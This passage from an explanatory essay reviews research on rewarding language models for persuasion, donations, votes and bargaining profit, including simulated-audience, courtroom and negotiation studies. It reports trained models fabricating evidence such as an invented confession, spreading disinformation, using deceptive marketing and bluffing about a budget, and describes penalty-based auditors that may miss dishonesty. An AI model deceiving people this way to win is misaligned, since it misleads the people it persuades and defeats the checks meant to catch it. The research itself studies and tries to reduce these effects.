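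The chatbot versions that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instruction, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment. Arguing with facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for winning signatures, at 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that let the model combine all the techniques. With so few conditions, a moderate correlation could have gone undetected, and all eight strategies did fairly well at winning signatures. Still, a campaign that chose its chatbot by survey answers could have picked the one that won the fewest signatures.

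The conversations changed the opinions of people who did not yet support the petition, but won signatures mainly from those who already did. Rewarding a model for attitude change would train it to persuade non-supporters, while rewarding it for signatures would train it to get existing supporters to sign.

The strongest result with real money comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Participants talked either with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a company that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. Afterwards they could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control group, people who talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more and those who talked with the model gave 21.3 pence more. The canvassers had to type everything, which probably put them at a disadvantage.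 When the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

Written appeals produce smaller differences. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, showed Americans six short posts from cancer charities and let them divide a bonus of $0.10 between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts. In the first experiment, with 658 participants, people trained in behavioral science wrote the other half. The average GPT-4.5 post received 14.2% of the bonus and the average human post 12.7%. In the second, with 642 participants, ordinary Americans competing for prizes wrote the human posts, and the figures were 13.3% for GPT-4.5 and 10.5% for humans.

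Those differences, 0.15 and 0.28 cents per post, are statistically reliable. But the six posts competed for the same ten cents, so the results show which appeal attracted more of the money, not whether AI appeals would increase total giving. Posts tailored to the reader's age, sex, politics and religion raised more than general ones in the second experiment but not in the first. Caffier and colleagues also note that people were giving away money the researchers had just handed them, which is easier than giving their own.

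In all of these experiments, the signature or donation was only a stated goal, and none of the models learned from the results.

### A survey answer, a donation and a vote

The table compares three outcomes by the same five properties as the earlier table of clicks, sales and profit, again with rough judgments.

| | Speed | Noise | Cost per observation | Attribution | Closeness to what is wanted |
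|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answer | Minutes | Moderate, since each person's earlier answer provides a baseline | A few pounds to pay a participant | Good with random assignment | Low to medium: opinions drift back and may not lead to action |
| Small donation | Minutes | Higher, with no earlier gift to compare it with | The same, plus the bonus | Good with random assignment | Medium: a real act, but with tiny stakes and someone else's money |
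| Vote | Weeks to years | Very high, since effects are so small | Impossible to observe individually where ballots are secret | Poor: the whole campaign contributes | High for the candidate, uncertain for the voter |

Votes are a much noisier measure than survey answers. Suppose survey answers have a standard deviation of 20 points after adjusting for starting opinions. By the rule of thumb used earlier for clicks, detecting the reward model's gain of 2.32 points would then take about 1,200 people in each group. Detecting a shift of one percentage point in an evenly divided vote would take about 40,000 in each group, even if the researchers could see the ballots.

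*AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature*, puts the realistic effect of political advertising at less than one percentage point of vote choice, so a one-point shift would be a good result. The closest experiments on elections are in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025). Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that about six minutes with a chatbot that favored Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her. But that shift was measured in survey answers. Participants in such studies are also paid for their attention, while a campaign would first have to persuade voters to discuss politics with a chatbot.

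### Persuasive or manipulative?

In the *Science* study, prompts that relied on psychological technique did worse than prompts that asked for facts. Telling the model to reframe an issue in terms of the listener's moral values was less effective than simply telling it to be persuasive. Emotional pressure may also do badly with donors. In *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, Petrova, Sokol and State (2026) analyzed 1,017 conversations in which one person asked another to donate. Donation rates were about 23 percentage points lower when the persuader appealed to guilt, but guilt may not have caused the difference, since people may resort to it when they are already failing.

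Science Media Centre Spain summarized the 2025 studies as showing that chatbots persuade more by making many factual claims than by psychological manipulation. In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford (2025) calls their persuasiveness a good thing. David Rand, who worked on both the *Science* and *Nature* papers, told Science News, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth."

Other researchers give more weight to the false claims. In the *Science* commentary *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, Argyle (2025) sees an "extensive threat of misinformation" in these results. Béchard reports in *Scientific American* that a researcher who was not involved said apparent facts sway people whether or not they are accurate.

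The comparison with human experts supports that concern. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had lied, and false claims were as strongly associated as true ones with people feeling they had learned a lot. Akbulut and colleagues define rational persuasion as something that must withstand the listener's scrutiny. These listeners had little chance to apply any, because the AI sent 294 words at a time and replied within a second, while champion debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it was no longer more persuasive than debaters they had coached to beat it.

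The AI's effect lasted at least as well as the human one. After 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Opinions that people adopt without much thought tend to fade quickly, so this persistence suggests that the AI did not just overwhelm people.

A high persuasion score therefore doesn't show that a model is manipulative, because a model can earn one by giving good reasons. The score also doesn't show that those reasons were true. A developer who rewarded attitude change would have to measure accuracy separately, as Baidu had to score its ads for quality as well as for conversions. Some of the deception in these studies came from the experimenters, who instructed the models in the petition experiments not to reveal that they were trying to persuade.

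### What Article 5 prohibits

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits selling, supplying or using an AI system that influences people through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of distorting their behavior. To be prohibited, the technique must also appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A second prohibition covers systems that exploit a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both have applied since February 2, 2025, and since August 2025 companies that violate them have risked fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

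The EU AI Act does not prohibit training a model on attitude change in itself. The bans in Article 5 apply to systems on the market or in use, and the Act exempts most research and development before that point. If a party deployed such a model, the ban would apply only if the model's arguments were manipulative or deceptive, and 22 claims about housing policy don't meet that test just because there are many of them. A regulator could argue that a system is deceptive if it reliably makes seven false claims in a conversation, whatever its developer intended. The regulator would also have to show that a changed opinion on housing led to a decision that caused significant harm, which would be harder. The Act addresses political persuasion mainly through its list of high-risk systems, which includes those intended to influence how people vote. These systems are legal but must meet requirements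 such as risk management and human oversight.

### Nine minutes ahead

The reward model in the *Science* study created somewhat more pressure toward agency than AdLlama's did. It predicted a person's opinion at the end of the conversation, so it could give a high score to a reply that would help persuade them only later, such as a question that reveals what they are worried about. Choosing the highest-scoring reply each time can therefore produce behavior that looks planned, although the chatbot itself didn't plan anything or receive a reward.

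One of the eight prompts told the model to draw out the person's views before arguing, a method known as deep canvassing. This prompt was less persuasive than the basic instruction. With only one measurement, a few minutes away, stating facts immediately worked better. The model also could not act outside the conversation, and no later meeting with the same person counted toward its score.

A score based on opinions months later would favor a model that could build a relationship, but it would be far harder to train on. If only 15% of an effect lasted, as with the AI in the long follow-up, the reward model's gain of 2.32 points would shrink to about 0.34. Detecting a gain that small would take about 55,000 people in each group instead of 1,200, and all of them would have to return for the later survey.

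## Simulated audiences: models rewarded for sales, votes, likes and verdicts

Using real people's attitude change as a reward is expensive. Hackenburg and colleagues needed 56,283 conversations to build one reward model. A language model playing the listener can respond to an argument in seconds, so researchers can collect as many responses as training requires. These responses only simulate an outcome metric, since no person or market produces them, but they let researchers train a model to persuade people without misleading anyone in the process.

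Williams and colleagues used simulated users partly for that reason, and wrote situations in which harmful replies would earn approval. Two later experiments were not designed to reward dishonesty, but the trained models mostly became less honest, slightly in one experiment and drastically in the other.

### Twenty shoppers who never see the product

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, on three writing tasks: sales pitches for electronics sold on Amazon, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. For each message, the model received a product description, a candidate's biography or an article, with instructions to write persuasively while staying true to the facts in it. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

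GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters, each with a short biography, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the embittered Shakespearean actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. In the sales task, each character read two pitches, wrote down its thoughts and had to choose one product to buy. It never saw the description the pitches were based on.

El and Zou compared two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model wrote two pitches for a product and learned to imitate the one most characters preferred, along with the reasoning it had written before that pitch. Meta's character chatbots were trained with a similar method, rejection sampling, which used a reward model instead of votes.

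The other method, text feedback, also uses the characters' thoughts. A vote shows only which pitch won, while a comment can show which part of the pitch won it. The model therefore learned to predict the comments as well, by minimizing

−log π(winning pitch | facts) − λ · Σ_i log π(thoughts of character *i* | facts, both pitches)

Here π is the probability the model assigns to a text, the sum covers all 20 characters, and λ, which sets the weight of the comments, was 1. Both methods used the audience's votes as a training reward.

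To measure misbehavior, El and Zou had GPT-4o answer a yes-or-no question, called a probe, about each test message. The probes are cruder than their names suggest. The disinformation probe checks whether a message contains a number that its source doesn't. It would catch a post that put a bombing's death toll at 80 when the article gave it as at least 78, but it would miss an invented endorsement. The deceptive marketing probe checks whether a pitch recommends, justifies or minimizes conduct that would probably count as unfair or deceptive, so it doesn't directly test whether the pitch itself is false. In a check of 100 messages, human labels matched GPT-4o's on 88.

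### Three more pitches in a thousand

El and Zou presented the study at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. In the abstract, they report a 6.3% increase in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. In elections, they report a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and on social media, a 7.5% gain in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation.

The gains are percentage points above an even split. A 6.3% increase in sales means that the trained model won 56.3% of contests against the untrained version. Total sales could not rise, because every character had to buy one of the two products. If both sellers trained their models the same way, each would again win about half of the customers, and their models would keep any dishonesty they had learned. El and Zou describe this as a race to the bottom.

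The increases in misbehavior are relative to rates that were mostly low. The table shows the underlying rates and the win rate of the same trained model.

| Misbehavior | Model and method | Before training | After training | Relative rise | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive marketing | Llama, text feedback | 2.28% | 2.60% | 14.0% | 55.9% |
| Election disinformation | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 5.70% | 6.97% | 22.3% | 52.4% |
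| Populist rhetoric | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 26.69% | 30.01% | 12.5% | 52.4% |
| Social media disinformation | Qwen, text feedback | 1.66% | 4.79% | 188.6% | 57.5% |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts | Qwen, text feedback | 1.60% | 1.86% | 16.3% | 57.5% |

The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about three more deceptive pitches per thousand, while the rise in social media disinformation amounts to 31 more posts with disinformation per thousand.

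Two of the abstract's three headline pairs of figures also combine results from different models or methods. The 6.3% sales gain comes from Llama trained with rejection fine-tuning, whose rate of deceptive marketing rose by 5.7%, from 2.28% to 2.41%. The 4.9% gain in votes comes from Llama trained with text feedback, whose disinformation rose by 26.2%, slightly more than the abstract reports. The social media figures both come from a single trained model.

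The evidence for the 14.0% increase in deceptive marketing is especially weak, because the increase comes entirely from one of GPT-4o's three runs of the probe. In the other two, Llama's rate was 2.54% both before and after training. The sales result is stronger with a second audience, which El and Zou described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. There, the same model and method raised deceptive marketing from 2.44% to 3.58%, and the rate rose in all three runs.

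With other models and probes, misbehavior fell. Llama's social media disinformation dropped from 7.78% to 6.64% with rejection fine-tuning and to 5.53% with text feedback, even though both versions won more likes. Misbehavior fell in 7 of the 20 combinations of model, method and probe with the demographic audience, compared with 2 of 20 with the original characters. Averaged across models and methods, election disinformation did not change with the demographic audience, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell by 5.7%. Populist rhetoric is the only type of misbehavior that rose substantially in every test, and many real candidates also use it.

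Training could also increase deception while barely improving sales. Qwen with rejection fine-tuning won only 50.1% of sales contests, yet its rate of deceptive marketing rose from 0.91% to 1.43%. El and Zou report no comparison with a model trained on randomly chosen pitches, which would separate the effect of the audience's preferences from the effect of training a model on its own writing. Their study shows that rewarding simulated popularity can make a model less accurate, but the size and direction of the effect depend on the model, the task and the audience.

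### A confession that nobody wrote

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, using transcripts of real criminal trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. They took the transcripts from *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which had split them into separate pieces of evidence.

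One model plays a prosecutor, who receives the evidence in a case and has three turns to argue for conviction. After each turn, a larger model playing the juror gives its reasons and a probability that the defendant is guilty. An auditor can check the prosecutor's claims against the list of evidence, which makes fabrications much easier to spot than in an open debate.

The prosecutor's reward was

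*r* = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1 · *f*

where μ₀ is the juror's belief in guilt at the start, μ₃ is its belief after the third turn, and *f* is a score for using the required format. A neutral juror started at 0.5 and a stubborn one at 0.1. The reward did not depend on whether the defendant was guilty or the claims were true, although the prosecutor's instructions told it to be honest about what it presented. Wei and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on 1,121 trials, using the same method of comparing groups of attempts that DeepSeek had used for mathematics, and tested them on another 100.

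After 100 steps of training, both models shifted the stubborn juror's belief by an average of 0.86, up from 0.49 for Qwen3-4B and 0.37 for Qwen3-8B. The largest possible shift was 0.90, so the juror ended up about 96% sure of guilt on average. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The number of different misaligned tactics per trial rose by more than 25%, a smaller increase because several fabrications in one trial count as one tactic.

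A more skeptical juror led the trained prosecutor to invent evidence more often, from 73% of trials before a neutral juror to nearly all trials before a stubborn one. The stubborn juror demanded overwhelming proof but could not check it, so the prosecutor could satisfy the juror by inventing better proof.

One case involved two men accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. In its first turn as prosecutor, the trained Qwen3-4B relied mostly on real evidence, such as a constable's discovery of the clothes under a bed. The juror put the probability of guilt at 45% and mentioned that there was no eyewitness to the theft and no confession. In its next turn, the model invented a handwritten confession by one of the accused and pub surveillance footage timed at 8:17 p.m., although the trial took place no later than 1913.

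AdLlama could not have learned to respond like this, because readers never replied to it. The prosecutor could use the juror's objections to decide what to say next. Its reward came only at the end, so a turn that drew out an objection could lead to a higher reward. This creates more agency pressure than training on single messages, though three turns allow little planning.

*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) reports clearer signs of a strategy that extends over several turns. The researchers measured a simulated listener's belief during the conversation and rewarded the model for progress. The model learned to diagnose the listener's position before acting on it, although nobody had prescribed that order. This approach may work better on simulated listeners than on real ones. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to draw out people's views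 before arguing, it persuaded them less than a model with the basic instruction did.

Wei and colleagues found that, after the courtroom training, both prosecutor models also invented substantially more claims in each of two tasks they had not trained on. In one, the model played a seller trying to get a buyer to view a house with known features, such as a garage or a quiet street. In the other, it played a nutritionist advising a patient on how to have more energy. Qwen3-8B's count of invented claims more than doubled. A company that trains a model to persuade in one domain could therefore find that it makes things up in another.

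### Honest arguments also paid

Wei and colleagues recorded which of 42 persuasion tactics each of 8,800 arguments used, to find out which tactics moved the juror. They classed 11 of the tactics as misaligned, including false information, threats and "belief coercion", which means telling the juror what probability or verdict to reach.

A simple correlation between tactics and verdicts would mislead, because a case with strong evidence is easy to win with any tactic. The researchers therefore subtracted the average effect of each case, and of each combination of model and prompt, from both the juror's final belief and the use of the tactic. They then calculated the correlation between what was left:

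*r*_k = Corr(adjusted use of tactic *k*, adjusted final belief)

Misrepresentation, belief coercion and false information, the tactics that training had increased most, were among those most strongly correlated with larger shifts. Several honest tactics, including logical argument, were also correlated with larger shifts. These correlations don't prove that any tactic caused a conviction, but they suggest that the reward didn't distinguish honest from dishonest success, so training could reinforce whichever successful tactic the model found most easily.

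The classification is also lenient, because it counts appeals to guilt and fear, artificial time pressure and creating a sense of shortage as aligned. A shop assistant who pressures customers by suggesting that the boots are running out could pass as aligned, provided the claim isn't false. The measured rise in misaligned tactics may therefore understate the rise in manipulation.

The researchers also asked whether the prosecutor was deceiving the juror or failing to recognize its own inventions. They collected 100 fabricated claims from each of three stages of training and asked the model at each stage whether the claims were true. In one version, they asked directly, with the evidence in view. In the other, they returned the model to the point in the argument just before it made the claim and had the judge demand a truthful answer.

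Fabrications from later in training were easier to recognize as false, so training had made them more blatant. But models from later in training were worse at recognizing the same fabrications, and all the models did worse in the middle of an argument than when asked directly. Some false claims therefore look like deception, because the model could identify them as false, while others look like hallucination. This distinction is uncertain because a model that answers correctly when questioned may not have used that knowledge when it wrote the claim.

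### Putting a price on dishonest tactics

Wei and colleagues first tried telling the prosecutor which tactics were allowed. They also fine-tuned it on 614 arguments free of misaligned tactics, written by either the same model or OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. Both measures helped before RL, but much of the benefit disappeared once RL rewarded belief shift alone. In one trial, the model listed "No false claims or misrepresentation" among its rules, then invented a letter from the victim's secretary.

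They then subtracted a penalty from the reward:

*r* = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1 · *f* − 0.3 · Σ_k *x*_k

Here *x*_k is 1 if an auditing model finds misaligned tactic *k* anywhere in the argument and 0 otherwise. Suppose honest argument moves the stubborn juror from 0.10 to 0.60, for a reward of 0.50 before the format score. A prosecutor that uses three misaligned tactics to reach 0.96 gets 0.86 − 0.90 = −0.04, which is less than the honest reward. But one that reaches 0.96 with fabrication alone gets 0.86 − 0.30 = 0.56, which is more. Further fabrications don't increase the penalty, because it counts kinds of tactic rather than individual lies.

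The table gives the results for the two models with the stubborn juror. The changes are apparently relative to the same model before RL, except in the first three rows, which show the effect of the measure before RL.

| Remedy | Misaligned tactics, Qwen3-4B | Misaligned tactics, Qwen3-8B | What happened to persuasion or to the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of allowed and forbidden tactics | −6.2% | −13.8% | The benefit faded during RL |
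| List, plus clean examples by the same model | −19.2% | −27.2% | The benefit faded during RL |
| List, plus clean examples by GPT-5.4-mini | −45.1% | −16.4% | The benefit faded, but not completely |
| List and penalty, after 200 steps | −56.7% | −55.3% | Belief shift rose 27.3% and 26.0% |
| List, GPT-5.4-mini's examples and penalty, after 200 steps | −72.1% | −60.5% | Belief shift rose 31.0% and 48.5% |

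Training on belief shift alone had raised persuasion by about 76% for Qwen3-4B and 132% for Qwen3-8B, so the penalty removed more than half of that gain. Still, the penalized models were more persuasive and more honest than before training. In the stolen-clothes case, a penalized model brought the juror to 82% after two turns without inventing a confession, though it overstated some of the real evidence.

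The penalty reduced coercive tactics more than distortions of fact. One possible reason is that a single false claim can still gain more reward than the penalty removes, as in the example, while ordering the juror to convict may gain less. Another is that checking a claim against a list of evidence is harder than spotting an order.

The same model served as the juror and as the auditor that both imposed the penalty and measured the results, so some of the improvement could reflect dishonesty that it failed to detect. Human annotators agreed with 95% of its findings on 30 arguments, including some from penalized models. That is reassuring, but the annotators were reviewing the auditor's answers rather than assessing the arguments independently.

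The last remedy was to train the prosecutor to recognize fabricated evidence. It became almost perfect at this, yet used nearly as many misaligned tactics per trial as a model without that training. The penalty reduced misaligned tactics without making the model much better at recognizing fabrications. These results suggest that the prosecutor's lies didn't come mainly from an inability to tell what was false.

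### What real people would notice

The main objection to both experiments is that a model audience may reward falsehoods that people would reject. When a pitch for a watch case promised silicone, El and Zou's simulated shoppers could not have known that the product description never mentioned it. Real customers can read reviews or return the case. El and Zou suggest that real users might penalize fabrications, which would reduce the problem.

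The courtroom was even more favorable to lying. The juror's instructions said that the prosecutor might leave things out, but that any evidence it revealed was "always true". They also told the juror to update its belief by Bayes' rule:

odds of guilt after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the defendant is guilty than if innocent. The stubborn juror starts at odds of 1 to 9 for guilt. If a written confession is 100 times more probable from a guilty defendant, the odds become 100 to 9, or 92%. But if the juror suspects that the prosecutor would produce a confession, real or invented, against half of all innocent defendants, the ratio falls to about 2 and the probability of guilt to 18%. Much of the reward for fabrication therefore came from an instruction to trust the prosecutor.

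People also don't follow Bayes' rule as closely as the juror was supposed to. Cheng and colleagues describe several mathematical models of how human judgment departs from it. One, Grether's model, raises the likelihood ratio to a power β and the starting odds to a power α. With β at 0.5 and α at 1, the confession would bring the juror to 53% instead of 92%. They found that large AI models come fairly close to Bayesian updating by default. When they trained small models to persuade several kinds of decision-maker, belief change was 2.5% to 12% higher than after training with Bayesian ones alone. More varied listeners may make a simulation more realistic, but they don't reward the model for telling the truth.

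Language models can also be too easy to persuade. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) tested GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge and reasoning. It answered 56% correctly at first, but only 27% after three rounds of misleading persuasion. Persuasion toward the right answer raised its score to 94%. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) cites earlier work in which sustained pressure led models to assert that the Earth is flat. Bozdag and colleagues (2026), cited by Wei and colleagues, describe the same weakness in *Learning to persuade exposes how easily LLMs abandon correct beliefs*.

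Larger models and those trained to reason are harder to persuade, according to research cited in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026). This matters most for El and Zou, who used a small model, GPT-4o-mini, as their audience. The audience's design also affects how easily it is persuaded. *A Thousand Faces* (2026) tested one persuasion method on simulated people whose responses draw on personal experiences. The method succeeded 37% of the time, compared with 89% to 100% on three other benchmarks. But a lower success rate doesn't prove that an audience is more realistic, and the stubborn juror shows that an audience that is harder to persuade can encourage more lying.

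Experiments with people support the objection only in part. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. The researchers assigned the assistant a true or false answer to defend. In the first four conversations, some assistants were always right and others were always wrong.

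Participants learned which assistants to trust only when they were told the correct answer after each conversation. With that feedback, they went along 67% of the time with assistants that had been right and 21% of the time with those that had been wrong. Without it, the figures were 38% and 48%.

The argument itself did little to help participants judge whether the assistant's answer was true. In the first experiment, with 123 students, the assistant won the last conversation 82% of the time when its answer was false and 76% when it was true, a difference that could easily be chance. Even after seeing an assistant make four mistakes, 61% accepted its next answer, while Jones and colleagues would expect roughly 40% to do so by chance. True answers were more persuasive than false ones only among participants who were already very confident. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with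 the assistant's success.

These conditions made people unusually easy to persuade. The questions were hard enough that participants got only about half right, and in the first experiment the last conversation was about a question they felt unsure about. Few people would believe a claim that a Victorian theft trial used surveillance footage, but many false claims in advertising concern details that a customer can't judge, such as what a watch case is made of. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that false claims about politics were no less persuasive than true ones.

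The human evidence suggests that a simulated audience with no access to the facts is more realistic when real people would discover a lie late or never. A buyer who opens the package learns whether the case is silicone, so a reward that subtracted returns and complaints would discourage lying about the material. But a voter may never learn whether a statistic in a campaign statement was real, and a juror who convicts an innocent person may never hear of the mistake. Neither study trained a model on the responses of real people, so the rates of dishonesty they found can't predict the rates in an actual market.

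### An opponent with the same evidence

Neither experiment included an opponent who could challenge the model's claims. El and Zou's sellers competed for the same customers but could not point out false claims in each other's pitches. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) studied a contest in which each side could answer the other. Two debaters read the same story and argued for different answers to a question about it, and a judge who had not read the story chose between them.

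The researchers did not change the models' parameters, so persuasion was a signal for selecting prompts rather than a training reward. They started with 35 prompts that described ways of arguing, from rational argument to emotional appeal and deception. In each of 20 rounds, they generally kept the half that performed best and had a model write variations on them. In one version, prompts survived by winning debates, whether or not their answers were true, and in the other by helping the judge find the right answer.

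Prompts selected for persuasion did at least as well on new questions as prompts selected for truth, and their accuracy gap between old and new questions was up to 13.94% smaller. In one test with a small model and 10 questions, the correlation between a prompt's success in debates and the judge's accuracy was 0.89. Persuasiveness and accuracy can increase together when an opponent has the facts and can reply.

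The protection may weaken under further selection. In an example with 100 questions, rational arguments led for most of the 20 rounds, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two.

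## Money as a training reward: a simulated seller and simulated small businesses

Haggling ends in either a price or no deal. A program that knows the seller's costs can calculate the profit from that result without judging how well anyone argued. Training on profit may also teach planning better than training on a juror's verdict, because the most profitable move is often one that earns nothing today, such as refusing a poor offer or serving a customer at a loss to keep their business. Two studies from late 2026 trained models on simulated profit in settings where such moves increase total profit.

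### Three buyers, three products, seven messages

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Sell*, trained a model to sell three similar products to three buyers at once. Each buyer takes at most one product and has a secret maximum price for each, drawn at random between 40% and 115% of the list price. The seller knows its own costs and the list prices. It can send seven messages in total, with at most three to each buyer. For each message, it plans privately, picks a buyer, writes to them, and then quotes prices, accepts a bid or quits.

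A quick sale can be expensive here, because it removes a buyer who might have paid far more for another product. The reward comes only at the end:

*R* = Σ (price − cost) over items sold / Σ (list price − cost) over all three items

Anything a buyer pays above the list price doesn't count. If the seller breaks a rule, for example by quoting a price below cost or writing to a buyer who has already left, the session ends with a reward of −1. For sessions without a violation, Liu and colleagues call *R* the seller surplus extraction ratio.

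The seller and the buyers were all versions of Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba. Only the seller learned. The buyers came from an earlier project that had trained them to drive prices down.

In one published example, a model had three security-camera recorders to sell, with a combined list-price margin of $277.91. The untrained model immediately accepted $45.66 for the cheapest, a profit of $3.59. It then sold the middle one for $100 to a buyer who would have paid $252 for the best. The best went unsold because the remaining buyer couldn't afford it, and the model scored 0.171. The trained model sold all three, for $43.99, $140 and $240, and scored 0.813. A seller who knew every buyer's top price could have scored 0.876.

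This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of training because the buyers' messages differed between the two runs. In the trained model's run, the first buyer opened at $40, which was below cost, so the model never received the poor offer that the untrained model accepted.

### First the rules, then the prices

In the first 15 steps of training, the seller mostly learned to stop breaking rules. The share of items it sold fell until about step 20, as it began to refuse low bids, then recovered as it learned to make counter-offers that buyers accepted. Most of the gain in surplus came after the violations stopped.

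The table compares the trained seller with its starting point and with three much larger models, on products it had not seen in training. The three middle columns leave out sessions that ended in a violation.

| Seller | Reward | Surplus extraction ratio | Items sold | Sales to the buyer who valued the item most | Sessions with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, trained | 0.407 | 0.425 | 64.7% | 68.7% | 1.3% |
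| Qwen3-30B, untrained | −0.329 | 0.184 | 66.2% | 54.4% | 43.3% |
| Kimi-K2.6, with reasoning | 0.379 | 0.379 | 73.0% | 56.6% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with reasoning | 0.369 | 0.392 | 73.4% | 61.2% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 0.309 | 0.315 | 78.1% | 56.0% | 0.4% |

About two thirds of the rise in reward came from fewer violations. If the untrained model had cut its violations to 1.3% but bargained no better, its reward would have been 0.987 × 0.184 − 0.013, or about 0.17. That would have been an increase of 0.50, out of the total gain of 0.74. Better deals account for the other 0.24.

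The trained model scored 0.028 higher than Kimi-K2.6, with standard errors of 0.018 and 0.013 on the two scores, so the two models are nearly tied. The evidence for the trained model is stronger in six altered markets, such as one with five buyers and five products, where it beat the best larger model by 0.089 to 0.135. The larger models were general-purpose and had not been trained in this game, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6.

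The larger models sold more items for less money. Salesforce found something similar when untrained agents negotiated over a car's price, warranty, delivery date and other terms. In *When Agents Meet* (Venkit, Wu and colleagues, 2026), agents with information about the other side could usually tell what it cared about, but didn't trade concessions well. When sellers learned the buyer's priorities, they got worse results, and the share of negotiations that failed rose from 13% to 22%. A model trained to be agreeable apparently needs some other pressure, such as a reward based on profit, before it will hold out for a better price.

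### Probing, anchoring and bluffing

Liu and colleagues report that the trained seller learned to probe for what buyers will pay and to match each product to the right buyer. It also anchors, meaning it opens with a high price so that the haggling starts from there. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), an earlier study with profit as the reward, also reports that probing and anchoring emerged in training, though neither study rewarded these behaviors directly.

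The evidence for anchoring and matching is good, but it is less clear how much the seller infers about each buyer. The seller proposed 84% of ideal buyer–product pairs at least once, up from 55%. However, it could have reached 100% by quoting every product to every buyer. That strategy would less easily explain the rise in sales to the buyer who valued the product most, from 54% to 69%.

In the recorder example, the seller wrote in its private notes that the second buyer's $15 bid for the cheapest recorder might be a sign of a low budget. In fact, that buyer was willing to pay more than any other for the best recorder. The seller offered it to them anyway, at $240, because that recorder had the most potential profit and the buyer hadn't yet heard about it. A seller that simply offered expensive products first, near the list price, would have made the same sale.

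None of the study's six measures covers deception. The seller in the example was, if anything, too candid, since it told the last buyer exactly what the recorder had cost. But the project that produced the buyers includes a clear case of bluffing. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a model learned to buy products cheaply. It started with very low offers, raised them a little after sellers refused to deal, and finally learned to bid low again while persuading sellers to lower their prices. In one negotiation it had a budget of $56 but said of its $30 bid, "I can go no higher," and got the product for $30.

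The researchers describe this as persuasion. It is a false statement of fact, though one that many people expect in haggling.

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to bargain over groceries and other cheap goods, rewarding it according to its share of the available gain. If the seller would accept as little as $1 for a bag of rice and the buyer would pay up to $2, there is $1 to divide. To measure honesty, they had another model, GPT-5.2, rate how truthfully each side described its own price limit, from 0 for outright lies, through 2 for withholding information without lying, to 4 for full openness.

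Training the model as a seller moved the average price in its favor by 35% or 47% of the available gain, depending on the RL algorithm, and its honesty fell by up to 0.72 points. With one algorithm, the average price ended up above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer would have been better off making no deal. Training the model as a buyer lowered prices by about 45% of the available gain, and its honesty fell by 0.35 points. When one model trained in both roles against itself, it closed fewer deals, and buyer and seller together lost up to 14% of the available gain.

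Training on profit made these models less honest, but the profit may not have come from lying. Much of it seems to have come from tougher offers and an opponent that gave in to them. Before training, models that knew both sides' limits often misled the other side about their own, yet they got less than half of the gain. After self-play, the messages in a published example were as bland as before, but the offers had moved past what the other side could afford.

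### Ninety mornings at a wholesaler

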